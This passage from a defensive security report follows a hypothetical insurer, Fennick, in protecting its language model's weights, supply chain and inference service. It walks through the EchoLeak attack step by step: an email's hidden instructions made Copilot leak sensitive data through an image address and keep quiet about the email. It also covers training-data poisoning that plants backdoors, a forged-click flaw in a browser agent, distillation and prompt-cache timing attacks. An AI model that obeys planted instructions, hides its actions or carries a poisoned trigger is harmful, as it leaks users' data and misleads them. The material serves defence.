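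Fennick can reduce the damage without inspecting traffic between workers. GPU machines need the weight store only when they load a model, so the store could block them at other times and give them access only to the version in use. The small model that makes embeddings for the search service could run on a separate cluster in its own zone. A second zone for the main model would require more GPU machines, so most of the risk to prompts and weights remains.

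### Keeping out whoever controls the machine

Network policies also don't protect a model server from someone who controls the machine it runs on. For a rented virtual machine, that includes the cloud provider's administrators and anyone who has taken over the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. They can normally read everything in the virtual machine's memory.

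*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post critical of the AI developer, argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its cloud provider. Confidential computing is intended to protect the weights even if the provider is compromised. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's version extends this protection to GPUs, encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU and, on recent hardware, between GPUs in the same machine.

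The second part of confidential computing is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded. Suppose Fennick again rents a cloud machine and wants to run its model there:

1. Fennick uploads an encrypted copy of the weights and starts a confidential virtual machine.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that it loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report on its own state.
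3. The virtual machine sends both to a key server in Fennick's own building.
4. The key server verifies the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software Fennick approved.
5. If they match, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Confidential computing protects the model server from its host, but not from malicious messages that the server accepts. The cloud provider can't substitute an altered server without changing the fingerprint, which describes the software at launch. If an attacker later sends vLLM a malicious message, the attacker's program runs inside the protected machine and can read everything there.

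Its measured cost ranges from almost nothing to more than a third of throughput:

| Source | What they tested | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, long answers, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, SGLang as shipped | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, models answering at full load, default settings | 13–28% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, an older GPU | Under 10% |
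| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 that keeps switching between models | 31–41% |

The performance loss in confidential mode varies mostly with how often data crosses between the processor and the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that calculations on the GPU ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but each crossing had to wait for the one before it. By default, vLLM tries to overlap these transfers to save time. They can't overlap in confidential mode, so this feature only adds work, and turning it off recovered 57% of the loss. Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss on one GPU to under 1% with changes to SGLang that weren't yet standard.

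*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) similarly found that the overhead shrank as requests grew, because more calculation took place per crossing. Switching between models is the worst case, since every switch sends a whole model across. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reported 45% to 70% more throughput without confidential mode, which corresponds to the losses in the table. Yin and Wang work for a vendor, and many of their figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

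None of these measurements covers Fennick's arrangement of four machines. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks direct RDMA between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the processor's memory at both ends, with encryption each way. In Yin and Wang's tests, copying data to the GPU took about 6 microseconds longer when the software reused prepared memory, and about 1,360 microseconds longer when it allocated new memory each time. If each of Fennick's 200 exchanges per token included one such copy, a token would take between 1.2 and 272 milliseconds longer. Fennick would have to test its own software before relying on confidential mode.

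### Weaknesses of confidential GPUs

Asad and Grunseid write that the technology keeps weights encrypted in the GPU's own memory, while Yin and Wang write that the hardware blocks outside access to this memory but doesn't encrypt it. Yin and Wang's account is more convincing because it explains why calculations hardly slow down. The difference matters if an attacker can open the machine and tamper with the chips.

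The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect the most valuable models from hostile states, identifies several gaps in hardware protections. Commercial confidential computing doesn't cover physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, rely on the CPU's protection to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in the CPU could expose the GPU too. Current hardware also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data.

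Another gap affects customers who share a large machine. A program on the host controls which GPUs can exchange data, and Yin and Wang found that customers can't verify this program or its routing tables. Customers can check that their own GPUs are in confidential mode, but they have to trust that the provider connected them correctly. The critic's claim about cloud providers is therefore too strong for software attacks, where confidential computing offers protection, but largely correct for physical ones.

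Confidential computing is a low priority for Fennick's own building because the administrators who control the machines also control the model. It makes more sense for the rented cloud machine.

### Limiting how much can leave

If an intruder reaches the weights, the last defence is to limit how fast they can be copied out of the network. Fennick's 800-gigabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte per second and about 22 hours at 10 megabytes per second. The slower rate leaves time to notice the theft, but only if someone is monitoring the network, since the whole transfer could finish over a weekend.

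Egress control means limiting what may leave a network, to which destinations and how fast. It suits model weights because they are so much larger than the answers a model produces. If Fennick's 600 employees each ask 20 questions a day and each answer is 2 kilobytes of text, the day's answers come to 24 megabytes. The model is as large as 33,000 days of answers. Fennick could therefore set up quite strict controls:

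1. Block all outgoing connections from the cluster, the weight store and the tuning server, except those on a list.
2. Limit the rate at the boundary of this group to 1 megabyte per second, more than a thousand times the average flow of answers. Copying the model would then take over nine days.
3. Limit the daily total to 1 gigabyte, about 40 times normal use. That stretches the theft to 800 days.
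4. Alert an administrator well before the total reaches the limit.

The boundary has to surround both the weight store and the GPU machines, because the store sends them 800 gigabytes whenever they load the model. The limit also belongs on a separate device, because an intruder with full control of gpu-1 could remove a limit that gpu-1 enforced. Backups of the model would exceed the daily limit, so Fennick would have to move them on encrypted disks.

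*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the general argument for such limits, which is that an attacker can't steal more than 10 gigabytes by any method if only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre. Defenders can tighten the limit by compressing the answers, since ordinary text compresses well. The paper also suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.

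*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that an attacker can also compress the weights to steal them faster, so the times above are upper limits. Fennick may be at greater risk than average because the original model is public. A thief needs to steal only Fennick's changes to it, which may compress much further.

A limit on volume alone has two other weaknesses. First, it would protect a provider with heavy traffic far less than it protects Fennick. A provider whose public chatbot gives 500 million 2-kilobyte answers a day sends out a terabyte daily in normal use, and a thief could hide a terabyte of weights in that traffic within weeks. Second, the claims files, which Fennick most needs to protect, are small enough to steal without exceeding the limit. If each of the 90,000 files contains 100 kilobytes of text, the collection is 9 gigabytes, and an intruder could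 take all of it in nine days under the daily limit. An intruder who wanted only 2,000 files could take them in one day without reaching it.

### What the laboratories do with their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, shaped much of this discussion. It defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the highest level and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

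Thiergart and colleagues describe what that level, SL5, might require. They put the weights and all the machines that use them in "weight enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything larger must travel on encrypted physical media. The GPUs encrypt all traffic between them and run only signed code. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

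According to the draft, the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. The limit is mainly for laboratories that use their best models internally to automate research, so it largely avoids the public provider's problem. However, it might make training a model across several buildings impossible if it keeps the machines from exchanging enough data. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

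Anthropic's published controls are less strict but closer to what a company could adopt today. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data around its weights. It hoped eventually to lower them until an attacker would struggle to copy a model unnoticed, even after compromising much of the company. Anthropic also required a second person to approve each employee's request for access to weights, and that access expires automatically. It wrote that it might one day have to move weights to disconnected networks.

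*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the following summer Anthropic had gone further, blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. It had also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. These are zero trust measures, though Anthropic doesn't call them that. It doesn't specify whether the identity checks extend to traffic between the workers that share a model.

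*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic's security controls target criminals, activists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods are out of scope, and Anthropic says that no leading developer can yet stop them. The company lists ten controls for protecting model weights, including network segmentation and limits on outgoing data, but it redacted caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how complete the limits on outgoing data are.

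These barriers exist only if they are configured correctly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests because test environments that were supposed to be offline were connected to the internet. The company now wants testers to verify the isolation before every test. Fennick can check its own isolation by trying to reach an outside address from each GPU machine after every cluster change, before loading the model.

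## Verifying code, data and model files before they run

Even on an isolated network, Fennick's GPU machines run whatever software and model files Fennick loads onto them. The original model, vLLM and hundreds of Python packages all come from outside the company. The monthly retraining uses documents that policyholders and repair shops sent in. A tampered package that arrives through the build system would never have to pass the gateway, and neither would a malicious model.

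### Seven handovers

*Sentry* (2025) notes that attackers can tamper with datasets and models at different stages, and argues for an integrity check at every step. At Fennick, a new model goes through seven handovers before it answers a question. One involves a container image, which is a program packaged with the other software it needs.

| Handover | What Fennick takes on trust | Control |
|---|---|---|
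| Dataset | These are the documents that the data scientists approved | Hash of the approved dataset |
| Training job | The tuning server ran the approved program on the approved data | Provenance record, credentials for this job only |
| Dependency | An outside package contains what its developers wrote | List of exact versions and hashes |
| Container image | The packaged software matches Fennick's source code | Signature and admission check |
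| Model file | The weights came from the training job, and loading them runs no code | Signature, numbers-only format |
| Registry entry | The "current" version is the one that an administrator approved | Separate permission to change it |
| Deployment | gpu-1 loads the files that the registry names | Hash check during download |

A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's hash so that users can detect later changes. But if Fennick keeps a model and its hash together in the weight store, an intruder there can replace both. A signature prevents this because creating one requires a private key that isn't kept in the weight store.

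A provenance record describes how a file was made. The common format is SLSA, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists its contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of all inputs. For Fennick's November model, the record would include the hashes of the original model, the claims dataset and the training software.

Separate credentials limit what an intruder can do at any one step. Fennick could divide the work among a data job, a training job and a release job, each with its own workload identity, instead of letting the tuning server write to both the registry and the weight store. The training job would write only to a folder for candidate models. The release job would test and sign a candidate, and an administrator would then mark it as current. An intruder in the training job could still produce a bad model, but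 the model would have to pass the tests and get the administrator's approval before becoming current.

### Signing and checking one model

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign all of a model's files together, with one command to sign and another to verify. It works with Sigstore, a system that replaces long-lived signing keys with short-lived certificates. Fennick could run its own copy of Sigstore and use it like this:

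1. The training job writes the model as 160 files of 5 gigabytes each. It adds configuration files and a chat template, which arranges each question in the layout that the model expects.
2. The release job tests the model, calculates the hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list, the manifest.
3. The release job creates a new pair of keys and proves its workload identity to Sigstore's certificate authority. It receives a certificate that links the public key to the release job and expires within minutes.
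4. The release job signs the manifest and deletes the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The release job saves the signature next to the model.
6. gpu-1 downloads the model, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
7. gpu-1 verifies the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the signer was the release job. A valid signature from any other program isn't enough.
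8. If a file, hash or signature is missing or wrong, vLLM doesn't start.

The certificate has expired by step 6, but the log entry shows that it was valid when the release job signed. The log also helps Fennick notice unexpected signatures. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job signs directly. Fennick's release job signs after the tests, so a signature also means that the model passed them.

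The manifest has to include small files, such as templates and metadata, as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these files when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the entire release prevents this attack.

An intruder who controls the weight store can't forge a signature, but can supply last year's model, whose signature is still valid. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, therefore recommends checking the model's name and, where possible, its version as well as the signer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the transparency log records who signed a file but not which registry delivered it, so the log doesn't help much here. Even if Fennick signs every model, it should therefore restrict who can change the registry entry.

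### Checks that finish too early

Kubernetes can run an admission check before it starts a program and refuse container images without the right signature. KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes, often downloads the model after this check, as the program starts. When it does, the check covers the serving software but not the model's weights.

One solution is to package the model as a container image too, so that the existing check covers it. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, this roughly doubled the first start-up time compared with an ordinary download. Later starts on the same machine took 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes for downloading the model again. The other is to verify the files in the program that downloads them. Calculating hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while rereading the files afterwards added 53%, or about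 20 minutes.

By July 2026, Kliukovkin, who wrote KServe's newer support for packaged models, had proposed the second solution to the project, but KServe hadn't adopted it. Publishers are further along with signing models than users are with verifying them. NVIDIA, for example, signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, but most people who download one still have to set up verification themselves.

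### When the signed model isn't the one that runs

Many people run a quantized model, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At about 4 bits per weight, Fennick's model would shrink from 800 gigabytes to a little over 200 and fit on one GPU machine. But quantization changes every weight file, so the original signature no longer matches them. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), each such change to a model, including further training, requires new hashes and a new signature.

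The person who quantizes a model is often a volunteer with no connection to its developer. They can sign the result, but the signature doesn't prove that they started from the developer's weights or left them otherwise unchanged. Someone else could check by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models in the GGUF format to see whether this was possible. None recorded the full build environment, which includes compiler settings and can affect the result.

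Liu and Tsai found the missing settings for four repositories and recreated seven of eight quantized files exactly, but this took more investigation than an ordinary user would do. Fennick would do better to quantize the model in its own pipeline and sign the result there.

### File formats that can't carry code

A signed pickle file can still run code as it loads, so a signature doesn't make a file safe to open. Safetensors, a format that the model-sharing site Hugging Face introduced in 2022, has no instruction for running a function. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), a Safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header gives the name and data type of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow.

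Safetensors can't store the model's architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. Serving software normally supplies this, but for an unusual model the publisher may provide Python code and ask users to turn on an option that runs it. That option brings back the risk of running malicious code, which the format had removed.

Pickle is still common among older models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures suggest that most publishers of new models have moved away from pickle, but they don't measure a fall from 45% to 9%, because only the earlier sample includes old repositories.

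PyTorch's default loader since version 2.6 accepts pickle files but lets them use only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 15.4% had a model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, and their users may not realise it.

### How often model scanners are wrong

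A scanner checks a model file for dangerous content before anyone loads it. Most scanners look for the names of risky functions, but harmless models use some of them too. For example, image-recognition model files often call Python's getattr function to rebuild the model, and an attacker can also use it.

Two studies tested the main scanners, and each team also tested a scanner of its own. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) used 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, including most of the files Ali and Case used.

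| Scanner | Malicious files missed: Ali and Case | Harmless files flagged: Ali and Case | Malicious files missed: Qin and colleagues | Harmless files flagged: Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2.4% | 36.1% | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield (Ali and Case) | 44.0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
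| DITTO (Qin and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

The results for Fickling are so different that the two teams probably handled crashes or warnings differently. Qin and colleagues also left out files that a scanner couldn't read, which favors ModelScan because it failed to read about a fifth of the files. An administrator should treat an unreadable file as a failed check.

The two new scanners, ModelShield and DITTO, also have weaknesses. ModelShield runs the model in isolation and monitors its effects on the system. Of the 37 files it missed, most did nothing harmful when run (some only printed a message), and one was mislabeled. It would probably also miss code that runs only on a particular date or machine. DITTO traces what a pickle file would do and uses a language model to judge those actions. When Qin and colleagues switched to a different language model, DITTO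 missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 3,500. This count is a minimum because it includes only the files that ModelShield caught. If a scanner wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless files, an administrator would see about 1,000 false alarms for every malicious file and would soon start ignoring the alarms.

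Fennick can largely avoid the problem by accepting only Safetensors files. If it needs a model that is available only as a pickle file, it can convert the file on a disposable machine with no network connection and no credentials.

### Two compromises and the checks that would have stopped them

One of the 41 malicious models contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker and lets them type commands on the victim's machine. The model had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it. A rule against formats that can carry code would have blocked the model before it loaded. Fennick's ban on outgoing connections would probably have stopped the reverse shell from reaching the attacker, but not other malicious code in the file.

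The compromise of LiteLLM, the gateway software, was harder to stop because the attacker used the project's own release system. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. In May 2026, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key.
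2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held an access token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The tool only needed to propose code changes, but this token could change anything.
3. The attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to remove restrictions on the release system, and pointed it at a repository with malicious code.
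5. The attacker requested a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster.

The release system then built, signed and published the malicious version. It was available for about two hours on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could access. The number of victims is unknown, since many downloads may have come from automated systems, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

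A signature check would have accepted this version because it came from the official release system. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would have stopped the attack at step 2. The office device requirement might have stopped it at step 5, but Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could also have removed that requirement.

LiteLLM's users could also have protected themselves. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the incident, the malicious package reached people who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version. If Fennick had listed an earlier version and its hash, its build system would have kept installing that one. Waiting a few days before adopting any new version would also have worked. But a waiting period delays security patches too, so an administrator needs a way to exempt urgent ones.

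Attackers had also published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March. According to the Korean summary, they used a stolen upload token that time, so a provenance check could have helped if LiteLLM had published records of its official builds. Packages from well-known publishers can be hijacked too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that attackers released two malicious versions of that package within about half an hour in November.

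### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Signatures and provenance records show where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not how it behaves. Suppose a dishonest repair shop sends Fennick hundreds of estimates containing an unusual phrase, along with text that teaches the model to describe such claims as low-risk. The estimates look like ordinary documents, so the data scientists include them in the training data. Every check in the table passes, because the dataset's hash is correct, the authorised job trains the model, the weights are in Safetensors format and the release job signs them.

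An attacker may need only a few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included such documents. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data used to train an existing model further. If Fennick trains on its 90,000 claims files, 250 would be less than 0.3% of them.

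The main backdoor in that study made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Subtly changing how a model judges insurance claims may be harder, and Fennick's model is about 30 times larger than the largest trained from scratch in the study. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a large amount of clean data will cancel the effect of a small amount of poisoned data.

Fennick's tests before release would probably miss the backdoor, because nobody at Fennick knows the phrase that triggers it. Limiting how many training documents can come from one repair shop would help more. Provenance records also help once someone discovers the fraud, because they show which models Fennick trained on the shop's documents and has to replace.

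### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a person proving that their income is below the limit for a benefit without disclosing the income.

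For a language model, the statement has the form C(x, w) = y, where x is the question, w is the secret weights, y is the answer and C is the model's calculation. The provider rewrites C as a series of additions and multiplications. Some steps in a neural network don't fit this form, so the provider proves those by showing that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The customer can then verify the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. A proof of inference would show that the provider used the promised model and not a cheaper one. A proof of training could show that a particular program produced the weights from a particular dataset, without revealing the claims files in it.

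Proofs for large models are slow to generate. In 2024, *zkLLM* reported a proof for one inference with a 13-billion-weight model in just under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for Fennick's model would take nearly eight hours, while the answer itself takes 3 seconds. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving every answer as it is given would require a system thousands of times faster than zkLLM.

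Proofs of training are further from practical use than proofs of inference because training repeats the calculation over a whole dataset. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research concerned inference and little covered training or data preparation. The one proposal they found for verifying the whole process had no implementation.

Fennick would gain little from a proof of inference on its own machines, since it controls both the model and the hardware. For a rented machine, confidential computing offers similar assurance with far less computation, though Fennick would have to trust the chip manufacturer. A proof of training wouldn't expose the dishonest repair shop either, because it would only confirm that Fennick had trained the model correctly on the documents it chose.

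## Attacks that pass through permitted access

The dishonest repair shop's estimates reached Fennick's model because a permitted sender supplied them in a permitted format. Requests to a running model can do harm in the same way. Suppose Fennick now has a sidecar in front of every service, short-lived credentials and strict network policies, and every check works correctly. An attacker can still do damage using only requests that the rules allow:

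| Attack | What the policy server receives | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A valid token and certificate from an employee's laptop | The employee may read the file |
| Dishonest employee | The same, from the real employee | The employee may read the file |
| Prompt injection | A file request from the search service on an employee's behalf | Both the service and the employee may read the file |
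| Copying the model's behaviour | Ordinary questions | Claims staff may ask questions |
| Timing a shared cache | Ordinary questions | The leak is in the delay before the answer, which isn't part of the request |

### Stolen credentials and dishonest employees

A valid token and certificate don't establish who is using them or what that person intends. Rose and colleagues accept that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and company computer may still be able to open the employee database. They expect attackers to target accounts that normally have access to what the attackers want. A thief who wants bank details would therefore target one of Fennick's claims employees rather than an administrator.

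Palo Alto Networks' *Contain the SSO Blast Radius* (2026) describes a wave of phone calls in which the attacker persuades an employee to complete a real login, then uses the resulting session to take data from the company's online applications. At Fennick, the caller would also need the employee's laptop, because the gateway checks the laptop's certificate. But a caller who persuaded the employee to install a remote-control program could use both the session and the laptop, as a dishonest employee already can.

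Narrower access rights reduce what an attacker can read with a stolen account. Each claims employee can read 2,000 of Fennick's 90,000 files, so one stolen account exposes about 2% of them. Fennick could limit each employee to the 60 or so files they are working on, but anyone covering for a sick colleague would then need new permissions first.

Anomaly detection can catch some of the remaining attacks. Rose and colleagues distinguish a "singular" check, which considers each request by itself, from a "contextual" one, which also considers the account's recent history. Their example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. If the officer suddenly requests more than 100, a contextual check can raise an alert, while a singular check would approve every request. They prefer contextual checks but give no detection rates.

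Suppose Fennick adopts the same threshold. A thief who could otherwise download all 2,000 files in minutes would need 20 working days at 100 a day to avoid an alert, which gives Fennick time to discover the theft some other way. However, a thief who wants only 50 particular files can take them in one morning without an alert. The threshold also produces false alarms. If Fennick has 400 claims employees and each has one unusually busy day a year, someone has to investigate about eight false alarms a week.

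For rare and powerful operations, Fennick can require a second person's approval, as it already does for Ray jobs. This protects well against one dishonest administrator, but less well against an intruder who has stolen several people's credentials, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

### A document that gives orders

Delegated identity solved one version of the confused-deputy problem, since Fennick's search service can no longer fetch files the employee is not allowed to read. Prompt injection creates another version, in which an outsider misuses the employee's rights. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stretch of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a document.

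The best-documented case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it worked:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, but the email's instructions seemed to address the human reader, so the classifier let them through.
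2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put the most sensitive details it had found into the web address of an image, and included the image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary outside links but missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It could load images only from approved sites, so the attacker had routed the address through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch other addresses.
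5. The Teams service requested the image from the attacker's server, and the address of that request contained the stolen details.

The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so a policy engine would have had no grounds to deny access. Arceo and Narsing's permission filter wouldn't have helped either, because it removes only documents that the user isn't allowed to see.

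EchoLeak showed that prompt injection could steal data from a widely used product, but it is not evidence that such attacks were common. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, though its only known use was a demonstration by the researchers who found it. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and neither had evidence of a real victim when they published in June.

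A repair shop could try something similar by hiding instructions in an estimate. Fennick's egress controls would stop the GPU machines from contacting the shop's server, but the answer appears on the employee's laptop, which can reach the internet. The claims application should therefore display answers as plain text, without images or working links. This would close the route, with the minor inconvenience that employees would have to look up linked documents themselves.

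Other defences are less certain to work or make the model less useful. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and telling the model never to obey it, but a model may still do so. Filters can catch familiar wording, though EchoLeak got past both a classifier and a link filter. Keeping outside text away from internal documents altogether is a stronger defence. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, though Copilot then misses some relevant information. Fennick can't go that far because its model's main purpose is to summarise outside documents. But it can have the model read one claim at a time, so that a malicious estimate can expose only the claim it belongs to.

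Human approval matters more when an assistant can act as well as answer questions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published ways to break AI agents. One team, at Manifold Security, found that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's email and calendar. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real, and six lines of code could forge one. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" and high severity by default, so asking the user reduced the danger but didn't remove it.

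Approval also takes time. If Fennick's overnight agent proposes 300 actions a night and a reviewer needs one minute for each, the review takes five hours a day, and a bored reviewer will start approving without reading. Fennick would do better to require approval only when an action would send something outside the company or change a payment.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes an attack when someone does it with another company's model without permission.

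Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of carrying out distillation attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the prompts were harmless by themselves, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning. The pattern became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

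The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a Fennick employee would reach in seven weeks of ordinary work. A limit on each account therefore does little against an attacker who can open thousands. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

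Detection has to look across accounts and over time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because the evidence in a single query may be weak but accumulates over many. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, yet MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Detection gave Anthropic good information about the campaign but didn't prevent millions of exchanges. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, citing evidence such as internet addresses and account details. Its broader claim, that the rivals' progress depends in significant part on copying, is less certain because it gives no measurements of how much their models improved. Anthropic also uses that claim to argue for export controls, which it already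 supported.

Another possible defence is a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's answers that may carry over into a model trained on them. *DistillGuard* (2026) classes watermarking as a way to identify copies afterwards, so a watermark might support a legal claim but wouldn't prevent the copying. The paper also separates distillation from attacks on the weights themselves, although in 2024 researchers used carefully chosen queries to recover part of the weights of some production models, namely the projection layers.

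Fennick has an easier problem than Anthropic because only its own employees can get accounts. If it limits each employee to 200 questions a day, ten times normal use, an intruder with one account would need 750 days to collect 150,000 answers, the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. An intruder with 50 accounts would need 15 days, but 50 accounts at ten times normal use should be easy to notice. Egress limits would help much less, because 150,000 answers at 2 kilobytes each take up 300 megabytes, less than a third of what Fennick allows out in a day.

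### What a shared cache gives away

The timing leak that vLLM's cache salts are meant to prevent also affects commercial services. The most thorough test of them is by Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They wanted to know which providers reused stored work on earlier prompts and whether different customers shared the store. The main test went like this:

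1. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between one and 25 times, so that the service would store its work on it.
2. An "attacker" account, in a different organisation where the provider had organisations, sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. It asked for an answer of one token, so the response time was the time to the first token.
3. For comparison, Gu and colleagues also timed completely new random prompts.
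4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the matching prompts were faster. They counted a difference as evidence only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of these shared a cache between all customers for at least one model. At most of these providers, the victim had to send the prompt only once. A test cost less than nine dollars. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

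The attacker in this test already knew the first 4,750 letters of the prompt. Gu and colleagues could not reliably work out an unknown prompt one token at a time, because one more matching token saved too little time to detect and each wrong guess was itself cached, which spoiled repeated measurements. They expected the attack to be easier when the attacker knows the prompt's template and is missing only a few private details. Fennick's claims application uses such a template, so a curious employee would have to guess only a name or policy number.

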